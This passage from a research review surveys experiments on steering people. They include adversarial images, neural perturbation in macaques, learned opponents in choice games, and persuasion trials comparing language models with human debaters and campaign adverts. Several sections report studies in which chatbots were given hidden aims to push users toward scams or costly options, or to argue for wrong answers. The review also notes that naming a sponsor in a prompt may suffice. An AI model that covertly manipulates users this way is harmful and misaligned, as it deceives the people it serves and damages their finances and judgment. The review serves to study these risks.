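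The researchers then tried to teach people unfamiliar categories: four species of moth, four kinds of skin lesion, and healthy versus precancerous colon tissue. Everyone saw 128 training pictures and learned the correct answer after each one. A control group saw randomly chosen, unaltered pictures. The other group began with pictures rated easy using the robust model, altered at a budget of 8. The alterations shrank by half after each block of 16 pictures and then stopped, so the last pictures were ordinary. Both groups then took a test with 40 unaltered pictures and no feedback.

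Accuracy on the moths was 60% in the group with altered pictures and 47% in the control group. On skin lesions it was 47% and 38%. Guessing would give 25% on either task. Talbot and colleagues report gains of 33% to 72% across the three tasks, measured as increases in the margin above guessing, which on skin lesions rose from 13 points to 22. Training also took 20% to 23% less time. The alterations alone, without the selection of easy pictures, produced most of the gain in accuracy on both tasks where the researchers tested them separately.

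This result matters for steering because people who had seen the altered pictures then judged ordinary ones differently. At a budget of 8, the average change is about 5 levels, and the most obvious difference in one species of moth was larger spots on its wings. The participants had agreed to be taught and received correct feedback throughout, so it is unclear how much a person would learn from altered pictures alone.

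The experiment also suggests how such teaching could unintentionally mislead. Altered pictures of benign moles tended to become smooth, uniform blobs, which hides how varied real moles are. The lesion photographs came mostly from people with pale skin, and Talbot and colleagues warn that the model might exaggerate how melanoma looks on pale skin and pass that bias on to doctors.

### Pictures edited to win a choice

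*Visual Persuasion* (Cherep, M R and colleagues, 2026) dropped the limit on pixel changes. It examined what makes vision-language models (chatbots that accept images) choose one product, house, hotel or job candidate over another. The researchers first asked an image editor to make a picture more appealing while keeping the same item. In each later round, a vision-language model compared versions and explained its preference, and a language model turned that explanation into new instructions for the editor.

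The researchers also tested the pictures on 154 people. On average, people picked an original picture about 30% of the time, a picture edited once 56% to 62% of the time, and a fully optimized picture 62% to 68% of the time, depending on the optimization method. These differences are large, and the researchers found the edits using a general-purpose model as the surrogate, without any human responses.

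But at least two-thirds of the improvement came from the first simple request. Only one of the three methods produced final pictures that people chose significantly more often than the ones edited once.

When the three methods were compared directly, nine vision-language models chose the final pictures from Cherep and colleagues' new method 54% to 77% of the time, and those from the weakest method 13% to 31% of the time. People chose them 52% and 51% of the time, respectively, and their choices showed no statistically significant difference between any of the methods. The study was too small to detect slight preferences among people, but it would probably have detected a gap as large as the models'. The later rounds of the search therefore mostly improved the pictures for the surrogate rather than for people, and more searching can't fix this unless the surrogate also improves.

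The edits were visible and familiar from advertising: better furniture and plants in hotel rooms, twilight around houses, and business clothes on job candidates. A guest who prefers the nicer room sees the picture correctly, but is deceived about the hotel if the real one has no such furniture. Cherep and colleagues accept that some of these changes could rationally make an item more attractive.

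They also tested a countermeasure: an editor evens out irrelevant differences, such as lighting, before anyone chooses. After three passes, people chose the optimized pictures less often, but the pictures still had some advantage with the models.

### Driving neurons in monkeys

All these experiments measured what people said or chose. Neuroscientists have also run searches, mostly in macaques, in which the score is the activity of particular neurons. Kar and DiCarlo, in *The Quest for an Integrated Set of Neural Mechanisms Underlying Object Recognition* (2023), argue that the results should carry over to people because macaques match human performance on tests of object recognition. Researchers can also record from and interfere with macaque neurons in ways that are rarely possible in people.

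One approach uses live feedback from a neuron and needs no model of it. Medical Xpress' *These trippy images were designed by AI to super-stimulate monkey neurons* (2019) describes an algorithm called XDREAM, which starts with random textures, shows them to a monkey, and keeps and recombines those that make a neuron fire most. Over many rounds, the pictures came to look like distorted versions of real things, and they made neurons fire more than any natural image the researchers tried.

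In 2019, Bashivan, Kar and DiCarlo used a surrogate instead. According to MIT News' *Putting vision models to the test*, they first showed the animals many images and matched groups of 5 to 40 neurons in V4, an area in the middle of the visual pathway, with units in an artificial network. They then used the network to search for an image that would produce a chosen pattern of activity, and showed it to the animal.

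The resulting images contained patches of repeating texture and resembled no natural object. The Simons Foundation's *Recurrent Connections Improve Neural Network Models of Vision* (2019) reports that they made neurons fire at a rate 39% above the highest seen with ordinary images. The researchers also tried to strongly activate one neuron while keeping its neighbors' activity low, and for most neurons they largely succeeded. The images worked even though the model's predictive accuracy was only about 54% on them, compared with nearly 90% on ordinary images.

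Guo and colleagues worked deeper in the brain and made far smaller changes to the images. Over six days, they repeatedly showed perturbed photographs to the monkey, added its responses to the model's training data, and searched for new perturbations. The effect of the smallest perturbations rose 2.7-fold between the second day and the last, which suggests that repeated feedback can greatly improve a surrogate model.

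Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, used small changes to photographs to control several neural sites at once. They recorded from about ten sites at a time in the IT cortex of three macaques. On the first day, each monkey saw at least 10,000 photographs, and the researchers fitted a robust model to the responses overnight. They then used the model to alter new photographs to raise activity at chosen sites without changing it at the others, and showed these to the monkey the next day.

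In one example, a site that normally produced between 54 and 294 spikes a second averaged 514 with the altered photographs. When the researchers targeted combinations of sites, the typical shift was 2.7 standard deviations of a site's normal response (its whole usual range spans about four). The intended effect was about 2.6 times the unwanted effect on other activity. The alterations were nearly imperceptible.

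The control has practical limits. The model predicted that no single pattern would have the desired effect if added to every picture, so each picture needs its own perturbation. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues imagine augmented-reality glasses that compute the perturbations in real time. In a partial test, they showed monkeys quick sequences of views cut from ordinary smartphone photographs, to imitate eyes moving over a scene. The effect was about as strong as before, but they had prepared the views in advance. Although the stimulation is noninvasive, fitting the model required electrodes in each animal's brain.

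### Sentences that raise or suppress activity

Researchers have steered human brain activity with sentences. In *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*, Tuckute, Sathe and colleagues (2024) used fMRI to study the language network, a set of areas mostly in the left half of the brain that respond when someone reads or listens. Five people read 1,000 varied six-word sentences in the scanner. The researchers then fitted a formula that predicts the network's average response to each sentence from the internal activity of GPT2-XL, an early language model, for the same sentence.

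They then used the formula to score about 1.8 million sentences from existing texts and picked the 250 with the highest predicted response and the 250 with the lowest. Three new participants read these mixed in with the original 1,000. Compared with the original sentences, the response was 85.7% higher for the high-scoring sentences and 97.5% lower for the low-scoring ones. When four other people read the sentences grouped by type, the effects were smaller, at 12.9% higher and 56.6% lower. The direction of the effect is well supported, but its size depends on how researchers measure it, and the samples were tiny.

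The formula was built from five people's brain data, but it worked on the participants in these tests, who had contributed nothing to it. This is an important difference from the monkey experiments, which fitted a model to each animal.

The sentences found by searching for maximum activity in the language network were odd. "Turin loves me not, nor will" was among those that increased activity, while "We were sitting on the couch" was among those that suppressed it. Across 2,000 sentences, the response tended to be higher when a sentence was improbable, ungrammatical or implausible, though each of these correlations was only about 0.3. The most likely explanation is that the language network works harder on sentences that are difficult to understand. Nothing suggests that the odd sentences would be more convincing than ordinary ones.

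### From neural activity to belief

Strong effects on neurons can leave what a person perceives almost unchanged, and belief is much further removed from the visual neurons than perception is. The image studies use the same measure of how much an image may be changed, so their results can be put on one scale.

| Budget | Average change, out of 255 levels | Effect on IT neurons in a monkey (Guo and colleagues) | Effect on people's reports (Gaziv and colleagues, 2023) |
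|---|---|---|---|
| About 4 | 2.6 | Pictures from a neuron's least preferred category drove it as strongly as its most preferred category | Prescribed animal still chosen less than 10% of the time |
| About 10 | 6–7 | About 310 spikes a second, against 216 for the preferred category | Prescribed animal chosen just over 10% of the time |
| 30 | 20 | Not tested | Prescribed animal chosen about 60% of the time |

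Individual neurons thus reached or passed their strongest normal responses at budgets that barely affected what people reported. The comparison is rough, since the monkey experiment targeted single recording sites and the human one targeted a whole category. But Guo and colleagues also found that most of the pictures that drove neurons hardest did not look like the neurons' preferred objects, so a neuron that normally responds to another kind of object can fire at full strength to a picture that still looks like a dog.

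One reason may be that perception depends on many neurons acting together. The IT cortex has roughly 10 million neurons, and the 2025 experiments controlled about ten sites. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues also suggest that many different states of the IT cortex may correspond to the same experience, which would explain how their alterations could be powerful yet nearly invisible. They did not test whether the monkeys saw anything different, and they name this as a next step.

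They speculate that the same property could help someone influence more than vision. The IT cortex connects to the amygdala, which is involved in emotion, and to the prefrontal cortex. A perturbation could conceivably change activity in those regions without changing what the person sees. Bashivan had a similar idea for treating depression. If this worked, it would clearly bypass the person's judgment, but no experiment here has tried it in monkeys or people.

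Beliefs are even harder to target through brain activity. Whether someone thinks a politician is honest depends on what they remember, whom they trust and what they take the evidence to be, and no known pattern of brain activity could serve as an optimizer's score for any of this. Heart rate and pupil size, which researchers have given to a chatbot, are easier to collect but even less informative about what a person believes. Someone optimizing inputs to change beliefs or choices is better off measuring them directly, by asking people or watching what they do.

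## Algorithms that learn to steer people's choices in games and decision tasks

Algorithms trained on records of people's choices can steer new people toward a target option, at least in simple games where the algorithm controls what each choice earns. In one such game, people picked the target option about 70% of the time even though both options offered the same number of rewards. Language models given a hidden aim only by an instruction in their prompt have also changed people's hypothetical purchases and investments. The stakes in these experiments were small or imaginary, and participants usually didn't know that the algorithm or model was working against them.

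### Training an opponent on a model of the player

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, developed a method with two stages of training. In the first, people play a game with no attempt to steer them. A recurrent neural network, called the surrogate model, keeps a running summary of the game so far and learns to predict each person's next choice from their earlier choices and rewards.

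In the second stage, the researchers freeze the surrogate and train another network, the opponent, to play against it. The opponent earns a point whenever the surrogate does what the researchers specified, such as picking the left-hand option. Training takes hundreds of thousands of steps, far too many to run with real people.

The researchers then test the opponent on new people. The surrogate is still needed, because it tracks each person's actual choices and updates its summary after each one. The opponent uses that summary to decide what the person will see or earn next.

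Like Meta's click predictor, the surrogate may predict poorly in situations its training data doesn't cover. Dezfouli and colleagues used very small networks to limit this problem.

### How equal rewards can favor one option

In the first task, a person chooses between a left and a right square 100 times. After each choice, the person sees either a smiley face, worth one cent, or a sad face. Before each choice, the opponent sets whether each square would pay, and it must assign exactly 25 rewards to each side over the game.

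The loophole is that people see only the outcome of the square they pick. Let $b_t$ be 1 if the non-target square would pay on trial $t$ and 0 if it wouldn't, and let $p_t$ be the chance that the person picks that square. The number of non-target rewards the person can expect to find is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{100} p_t\, b_t \quad \text{where} \quad \sum_{t=1}^{100} b_t = 25$$

If the opponent assigns the non-target square's 25 rewards to trials on which the person is equally likely to pick either square, the person will find 12.5 of them on average. If it waits for trials on which the person has only a 10% chance of picking that square, the person will find an average of 2.5. The opponent assigns the target's rewards to trials on which the person will probably pick the target.

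Suppose someone picks the target 70 times and finds 20 of its rewards, and picks the other square 30 times and finds 3. They have found a reward on 29% of their target picks and 10% of their other picks, so they would reasonably conclude that the target is better, although both squares held the same number of rewards.

In simulated games, the opponent steered players toward the target by first rewarding it repeatedly. Once a player had settled there, the opponent used up the other square's rewards while the player wasn't choosing it and so wouldn't see them. It then rewarded the target only occasionally, which kept the player there while saving rewards for later. If the player strayed, it briefly rewarded the target more often. Some simulated players tended to return to the target right after an unrewarded try of the other square, so the opponent placed a reward on that other square on the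 very next trial, when they had just left it.

Dezfouli and colleagues trained the surrogate of human players on choices by 484 people and tested the opponent on 157 others, who picked the target 70% of the time. The surrogate picked it 76% of the time, so most of the effect transferred to people. The human data mattered a great deal, because the surrogate picked the target only 58% of the time when the opponent had been trained against Q-learning, a standard formula for learning from rewards.

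### Causing mistakes and exploiting trust

The second task tests whether people can hold back a habitual response. On 90% of 350 trials, people see a shape that means "press the space bar", and on the rest they see a different shape that means "don't press". The opponent could change only the order of the shapes and received no information about how the person was doing. The researchers trained the surrogate on data from 770 people and tested the opponent on 139.

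People made an average of 11.7 errors when the opponent chose the order of the shapes and 9.5 when the order was random. The opponent put more of the rare shapes toward the end, when people were more likely to make mistakes, but still spread them out, probably because a cluster would have made people more careful. The increase of about two errors is small, but the opponent could change only the order of the shapes.

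The third task is a ten-round trust game. In each round, an investor receives 20 units and passes any share of them to a trustee. The experimenter triples that share, and the trustee returns as much of the tripled amount as they like. People played the investor and earned a cent per unit, while the opponent played the trustee. To collect training data, the researchers had 232 people play with a trustee that made random repayments.

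One version of the opponent maximized its own earnings, and 209 people played against it. It repaid generously in the early rounds, then sharply less, and nothing in the last. It earned significantly more than the random trustee, a weak baseline, but the researchers did not compare it with a skilled human. The method also works for cooperative aims, since a second version that aimed for equal earnings, played with 155 people, left a smaller gap between the players' earnings.

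### A competition between models and intuition

Designers can also exploit the two-option task without a learned opponent. Dan and Loewenstein (2019), in *From choice architecture to choice engineering*, launched a competition to test whether quantitative models of choice steer people better than psychological intuition does. Entrants had to steer players toward one option across 100 choices while assigning 25 one-cent rewards to each option. They could submit a fixed schedule or an algorithm that adapted to the player, and the organizers tested the entries on 3,521 people.

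The best result came from an adaptive algorithm built on the intuition that people are drawn to patterns (Shani-Narkiss, Eitam and Amsalem, 2025, *Using an algorithmic approach to shape human decision-making through attraction to patterns*). As long as a player kept choosing the target, the algorithm gave rewards at regular intervals that gradually lengthened. If the player tried the other option, the pattern stopped, and it resumed only once the player committed to the target again.

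The 262 people who played against two nearly identical versions of this algorithm chose the target 69.8% of the time, compared with about 65% under the best fixed schedule. The 95% confidence interval for the algorithm's lead over that schedule was 3 to 8 percentage points for one version and 2 to 7 for the other.

*Behavior engineering using quantitative reinforcement learning models*, the organizers' results paper, nevertheless concludes that the quantitative approach was the most successful. Technion UK (2025) reports that the most effective schedule came from CATIE, a computational model of choice. The organizers probably compared only fixed schedules, while Shani-Narkiss and colleagues also included adaptive ones. If so, a quantitative model produced the best fixed schedule and intuition produced the best entry overall. The intuitive algorithm also beat the other adaptive entries, so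 live feedback alone can't explain its win.

Its 69.8% is almost the same as the 70% Dezfouli's opponent achieved under the same limit on rewards. The comparison isn't precise because the players were different, but machine learning had no obvious advantage here over a good idea about human psychology. Machine learning may be more useful in tasks for which nobody has such an idea.

### Assistants with a hidden aim

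Language models can influence people's decisions through conversation, without controlling the rewards. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people hypothetical decisions about either purchases, such as a fitness tracker, or emotional problems, such as a conflict with a friend. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones. For a purchase, the harmful options were a product with signs of an online scam, one that exceeded the budget, and one with a low price but a costly subscription.

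People rated the options, discussed them with GPT-4o for at least ten turns, and rated them again. One group had a neutral assistant meant to benefit the user. A second group's assistant had hidden instructions to promote one of the harmful options. A third group's assistant had the same instructions plus a list of psychological tactics.

In the financial decisions, people shifted to a harmful option in 61% of cases with the hidden aim alone, 60% with the added tactics and 28% with the neutral assistant. (The paper's abstract gives 62% and 36% for the first and last figures, so the gap between them is between 27 and 33 points.) In the emotional decisions, the same three figures were 42%, 42% and 13%.

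These gaps overstate the harm done by the manipulation alone. The neutral assistant moved people to the best option in 32% of the financial cases, so the gaps also reflect the good advice that the other groups missed. No group decided without an assistant for comparison. People were also choosing unbranded products for an imaginary customer, so they had few preferences of their own to defend.

Akbulut and colleagues used small amounts of real money in their experiments with Google's Gemini 3 Pro. In the finance experiments, people talked to a chatbot or read cards that favored one fund, then divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one. They could then stake a real bonus, $1 in the US, on their chosen mix. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition or donate some of their bonus to a campaign group the researchers had invented. The percentages below come from the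 published counts, and the rows about switching include only people who initially leaned the other way.

| Outcome | Cards | Chatbot with a covert goal | Chatbot also told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to the promoted fund | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Staked the bonus on their investment | 52% | 60% | 62% |
| Switched sides on a policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Signed a petition for the promoted side | 34% | 39% | 40% |
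| Gave bonus money to a campaign group | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Switched to the promoted supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |
| Gave up bonus money for a trial of the supplement | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The chatbot's advantage was largest for an imaginary investment. It was much smaller when people had to give up money, and the differences in those two rows were not statistically significant. Staking the bonus was not clearly a mistake, since the bonus could double but could lose at most half its value. The researchers suggest that talking to the chatbot helped people engage with the technical details of the funds, so some of the switching may reflect better understanding.

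Telling an assistant to manipulate people added little to the effect of giving it a covert goal, except in the health experiments. Sabour's list of tactics made no difference to how often people shifted to harmful options. A company that wanted its assistant to favor a sponsor might therefore only need to name the sponsor in the prompt.

### An assistant that is always wrong

People can't learn from a single conversation that an assistant is unreliable. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. In the first two experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, and it was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth conversation, it always argued against the person's own answer.

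In the first experiment, 123 students learned the correct answer after each conversation with the assistant. In the fifth conversation, the assistant changed the minds of 95% of students if it had always been right before, and 61% if it had always been wrong. Among another 128 students who were not told the answers, the figures were 90% and 89%. Persuasion was easy here because students had been unsure about the fifth question. By chance alone, about 40% would have switched.

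A third experiment, with 420 students, gave the assistant a harder task. The fifth question was now one the student had answered correctly, with 95% confidence on average, and the assistant argued for the wrong answer.

| Record in the first four conversations | Talked out of the correct answer, with feedback | Talked out of the correct answer, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
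| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

The difference between 38% and 48% could easily be due to chance. For other students, the assistant stated an answer without arguing for it. This changed 17% of answers overall, compared with 42% for conversations.

The students were somewhat sensitive to bad arguments. Jones and colleagues pooled all their experiments and estimated that, when people were 90% sure of their answer, the assistant's success rate was about 17 percentage points higher if it argued for the truth than if it argued for a falsehood. When people were 50% sure, the difference was about 1 point. People who already know something about a subject can sometimes spot a false argument, but they are the least likely to need advice.

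In the last experiment, 263 people received feedback and had either GPT-5 or another participant as their adviser. Their final answer matched the adviser's in 83% of conversations with GPT-5 and 65% of those with a person. The human advisers were ordinary participants who often had to defend an answer they thought was wrong, so the result is weak evidence of how GPT-5 compares with skilled persuaders.

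### Stakes and secrecy

Being steered cost people very little money in the two-option game. Against the winning algorithm, players who split their choices about evenly collected 28 rewards on average, while the rest averaged 24.6, a difference of about three cents. People might think harder with more at stake, but none of these experiments varied the amount.

The games are also artificial because the algorithm controls every outcome and the player knows nothing else about the options. Few real choices are like this, though a mobile game that controls when players get prizes comes close. The conversations are more realistic but involved far less optimization. All three research teams only prompted their language models, so their results don't show what training on thousands of recorded decisions would add.

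None of these studies told a random half of the participants about the opponent, which would directly test whether the effects depend on secrecy. In the two-option game, knowing would probably be enough to resist the algorithm, because a player who flips a coin for every choice will pick the target half the time and collect 25 rewards on average, whatever the algorithm does. In the trust game, however, the trustee still profited even though the rules make the conflict of interest plain.

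A conversation has no equivalent of the coin flip, since ignoring an assistant also means losing its good advice. A general warning is weak protection. Jones and colleagues told participants that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically, but many still gave up correct answers. Suspicion may not help much either. In the financial decisions in Sabour's study, 29% of people whose assistant used psychological tactics mentioned signs of a hidden motive without being asked, compared with 13% of those whose assistant had only the hidden aim. The two groups shifted to harmful options equally often, although the published comparison doesn't show whether the suspicious participants were the ones who resisted.

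Quick feedback on the correct answer worked better than either. Even then, students who had just seen an assistant fail four times in a row could not tell whether it was mistaken or had instructions to mislead them. Jones and colleagues point out that people rarely get such feedback when they ask an assistant about their diet, money or career, because the results arrive late and have many causes.

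## Persuasion trials that set AI against human persuaders and campaign adverts

In text conversations with paid volunteers, recent language models change political opinions more than champion debaters and professional canvassers do. They have also changed opinions more than a campaign advert did. Most of the effect fades within months. The instructions that make an AI best at changing opinions don't make it best at getting people to act.

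### How a persuasion trial works

A participant first rates a statement, for example that the US federal minimum wage should rise from $7.25 to $15 an hour. A computer then assigns them at random to a human persuader, an AI persuader or a neutral active control. After a conversation that often lasts about ten minutes, the participant rates the statement again. Random assignment makes the groups alike on average. If the final ratings differ by more than chance would explain, and people didn't drop out of one group more than another, the conversations must have caused the difference.

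Researchers usually estimate the effect with a regression rather than by subtracting one average from another. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues used a model of this form:

$$y_{\text{after}} = \alpha + \beta\, y_{\text{before}} + \gamma_{\text{issue}} + \delta n + \tau_{\text{group}} + u_{\text{persuader}} + v_{\text{participant}} + e$$

Here τ is the effect of one kind of persuader relative to the control group, in points on the 0 to 100 scale. The first rating and the issue account for much of the variation between people, which makes the estimate of τ more precise. The term n is the number of conversations the participant has already had, and e is leftover noise. The term u accounts for differences in skill between persuaders. Without it, 1,000 conversations held by 56 debaters would count as 1,000 independent tests of debaters. The term v similarly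 accounts for differences between participants, since some took part more than once.

### Early results

The first trials did not show clearly whether AI or humans were more persuasive. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) combined seven studies with 17,422 participants and found an average difference between AI and humans of 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero. But results varied between studies far more than chance would explain. Differences in the model, the topic and the format together accounted for most of this variation, although the analysis included only twelve comparisons. Seven of the twelve tested single written messages rather than conversations, and five used versions of GPT-3, so the average is weak evidence of how persuasive a current model would be in a live exchange.

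One of the seven studies was an early version of *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). Unusually, both the people taking a quiz and the humans trying to persuade them had money at stake. The quiz takers answered ten two-option questions and earned a reward for accuracy. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or the wrong answer. The persuader was either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another participant, who earned money if the quiz taker chose the assigned answer.

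Quiz takers chose the assigned answer 67.5% of the time with Claude and 59.9% with a human. Without any influence, the figure would be about 50%, since the assigned answer was right about half the time. Claude's lead was larger when the assigned answer was wrong. People who took the quiz alone got 70% of the questions right, compared with 62% when a human was misleading them and 55% when Claude was.

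The human persuaders were a weak comparison. They wrote an average of 14 words per question, while Claude wrote 70, which suggests that the bonus didn't motivate them to try very hard. Claude's lead was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by roughly one point with each further question, mainly because people became less willing to accept its wrong answers. In a follow-up, DeepSeek v3 had no significant overall lead over the same human persuaders.

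### Champion debaters and professional canvassers

Hackenburg and colleagues recruited much stronger opponents for AI. Their four experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 participants, and three of the experiments dealt with opinions on ten UK policy statements. The AI persuaders were commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, prompted to persuade by giving information. None had been further trained to persuade, which can increase the effect. The researchers did not tell participants whether they were talking to a human or an AI.

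| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect compared with the control (pp) | AI's lead (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 13 conversations during the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research and 5 practice conversations | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | The list of issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

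The tournament winners were roughly the top tenth of 1,154 ordinary participants who had competed over four rounds. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters voted on which policy statements everyone would argue about. The canvassers came from a UK fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. The best performers in each of the three groups could win up to £1,000.

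Champion debaters moved people 3.6 points further than random laypeople, but the AI was another 4.6 points ahead of the debaters. It isn't clear that a different style of persuasion would have closed the gap. In 71% of the human conversations, the persuader reported relying more on stories, the other person's values or careful listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones, and the AI was 6.0 points ahead of them.

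An average could hide a few exceptional persuaders. But a typical layperson held only about eight conversations, so a good result might have been luck. Hackenburg and colleagues corrected for luck by pulling each person's result toward the average for their group. After this correction, nobody beat the AI, and the best human was 4 points behind. The correction makes outliers rare by design, so the researchers also checked the uncorrected results. Only 3 of 318 people did significantly better than the AI, while luck alone would produce about 16 if the humans were as good as the AI.

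The AI led on all ten issues, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. Its lead was 8.7 points among people who were initially fairly opposed to the statement and 3.7 among those who were initially fairly favorable, probably in part because the favorable group had less room to move.

The chat software put the human debaters at some disadvantage. The researchers disabled copying and pasting to keep them from using AI-generated text, which also prevented them from pasting in prepared arguments. The humans could not type while they waited for a reply, either. These restrictions would matter mainly if the AI won by saying more, rather than through better judgment about what to say.

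### Coaching the debaters and slowing down the AI

To test whether humans could catch up with the AI, Hackenburg and colleagues invited 43 of the debaters back for two four-hour coaching sessions. The debaters could practice against the AI, read its instructions and see how much each of their past conversations had changed the other person's view. They could also see what the AI would have written at any point in those conversations.

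Coaching changed how the human persuaders argued but had little effect on how persuasive they were. Their messages grew by 19%, and they made about 54% more fact-checkable claims per conversation, but their effect rose by only 1.0 point, which could easily be chance. Their gap with the AI shrank from 6.0 points in their original experiment to 4.1, and about half of that narrowing came from the AI doing slightly worse the second time. The table gives the original gap as 4.6 because it compares them with AI results from three experiments combined.

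The same experiment included a throttled AI, which had to write replies about as short and as slow as a debater's. Ordinarily the models wrote 294 words per reply and answered in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Delaying the AI's replies was easy, but the models followed length instructions only loosely, so the researchers adjusted the requested length each day to keep the overall average on target. For example, if the goal was 51 words and messages had averaged 60 halfway through, they would tell the AI to aim for 42 in the second half.

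The throttled AI was about as persuasive as the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to 1.6). Throttling reduced the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points compared with the same models at full speed.

This result suggests that the AI's advantage comes from the volume of information it provides. Throttling cut the number of fact-checkable claims per conversation from about 37 to about 12. Participants' ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much they had learned each fell by almost 12 points. Their ratings of how enjoyable the conversation was and how well the AI understood them fell by only about half as much. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims (on a logarithmic scale) accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. This count, called *claim density*, also predicted which groups of humans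 were more persuasive.

The experiment does not isolate the number of claims as the cause. Throttling made the AI's messages both shorter and slower, and the researchers did not test either change alone. People waiting a minute and a half for each reply may have lost interest. The researchers also did not assign the number of claims at random, so it may correlate with something else that persuades. However, the number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of words did.

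The comparison with the coached debaters is also hard to explain by the number of claims alone. The 54% increase amounted to about 1.6 extra claims, which implies that the debaters made between four and five per conversation after coaching. The throttled AI made about 12 in messages of similar length, yet it was no more persuasive. When the researchers compared humans and AI at equal numbers of claims, with the throttled conversations included, the humans were more persuasive by 1.4 points, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). Each of the debaters' claims seems to have been more persuasive, and the AI at full speed made up for this by making more of them.

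Even if claims are the cause, they could work in several ways. Each claim might add a little, or a long list might be more likely to contain the one argument that convinces a particular person. People might also take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case without weighing each one, or long, rapid replies could leave them less time to think of objections. The data can't distinguish between these four explanations. The first two are compatible with persuasion as giving people reasons they can inspect, while the last two come closer to overwhelming their judgment.

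### What remained after ten months

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues invited all participants to a follow-up survey. In the three experiments on policy, 2,782 people rated their opinions again, typically ten months after the conversation. Among these people, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4. The remaining AI effect was small but statistically significant, with a 95% interval from 0.4 to 3.3, while the remaining human effect was not statistically significant.

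Some of the effect remained after ten months, which is evidence that people had not just given the answer they thought the researchers wanted, since that motive should have been weak by then. The AI also kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did. This counts against the idea that the AI's many claims produce only shallow agreement, which should fade faster. But the remaining effect of a single conversation was very small, and the AI's lead over humans had fallen to 1.5 points. The practical importance of that lead would depend heavily on whether people have such conversations repeatedly, and the experiments didn't test whether the effects of repeated conversations add up.

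### Voters and campaign adverts

Opinions about presidential candidates are harder to change than opinions about policy, since most voters have heard the arguments many times. Lin and colleagues (*Nature*, 2025) tested whether AI could change such opinions before national elections in three countries. In the US experiment, 2,306 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The participants knew the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025).

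*AI chatbots can effectively sway voters* (Waldron, 2026) reports that a pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, while a pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. Among 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles, chatbots moved opposition voters about 10 points. The chatbot became much less persuasive when the researchers prevented it from using facts, which fits the later evidence on claim density.

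*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) adds that about a third of the effect remained a month later. It also describes a similar experiment on a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs, where the shift was more than 10 points. Voters probably had less settled views on psychedelics than on Trump.

Lin and colleagues included no human persuaders. The pro-Harris chatbot's effect was about four times that of adverts tested in the 2016 and 2020 elections, but the advert figures came from other experiments with different participants. A fairer test randomly assigns people to an advert or a chatbot within one experiment. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) did this for one of the two issues they studied in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, which reports a pair of experiments with 19,145 people and seven models.

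The issue was whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition, which is cheaper than the rate for outsiders. Participants watched a 30- to 60-second video advert by a human advocate, talked to a chatbot, or watched an unrelated video. The advert raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by an average of 20.3. An earlier study by Chen, Kalla and others had found no significant difference between AI and adverts, and the researchers attribute the change to better models.

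The comparison on the minimum wage is weaker because a technical fault showed a blank page to participants assigned to the advert. Chen and colleagues instead used the advert's effect from their earlier study, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. This gave 5.9 points for the advert and 13.6 for the chatbots. Without the adjustment, the advert's effect was 9.7 points.

The chatbots also had more time to make their case. A typical conversation contained more than 600 words from the chatbot, whereas the videos lasted a minute at most. The control group watched a video instead of chatting about something neutral, so part of the difference could come from the experience of talking to an AI. Adverts could still win more votes despite a smaller effect per person, because a campaign can show them to people who would never agree to a seven-turn conversation about tuition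 fees.

Anthropic's Claude models generally had the largest effects, and xAI's Grok 4 usually had the smallest. In the second experiment, where every chatbot argued against the participant's existing view, the estimates were 18.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 15.6 for GPT-5, 14.7 for Gemini 3 and 11.8 for Grok 4. The gaps between models ranked next to each other are small compared with the uncertainty, but the ranking was similar on both issues.

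Chen and colleagues also tested the instruction to persuade with information but, unlike Hackenburg and colleagues, found no overall benefit. The instruction seemed to help Claude and Grok slightly, but GPT-5's effect was 11.0 points with it and 20.4 with a plain request to persuade. A language model then rated thousands of the conversations for ten strategies, and explicit use of sources and numbers was unrelated to how far people moved. The ratings scored citing evidence from 1 to 5 and did not count claims, so this result doesn't refute the theory about volume. But the findings do suggest that telling a model to use facts can make it worse at some other part of persuasion.

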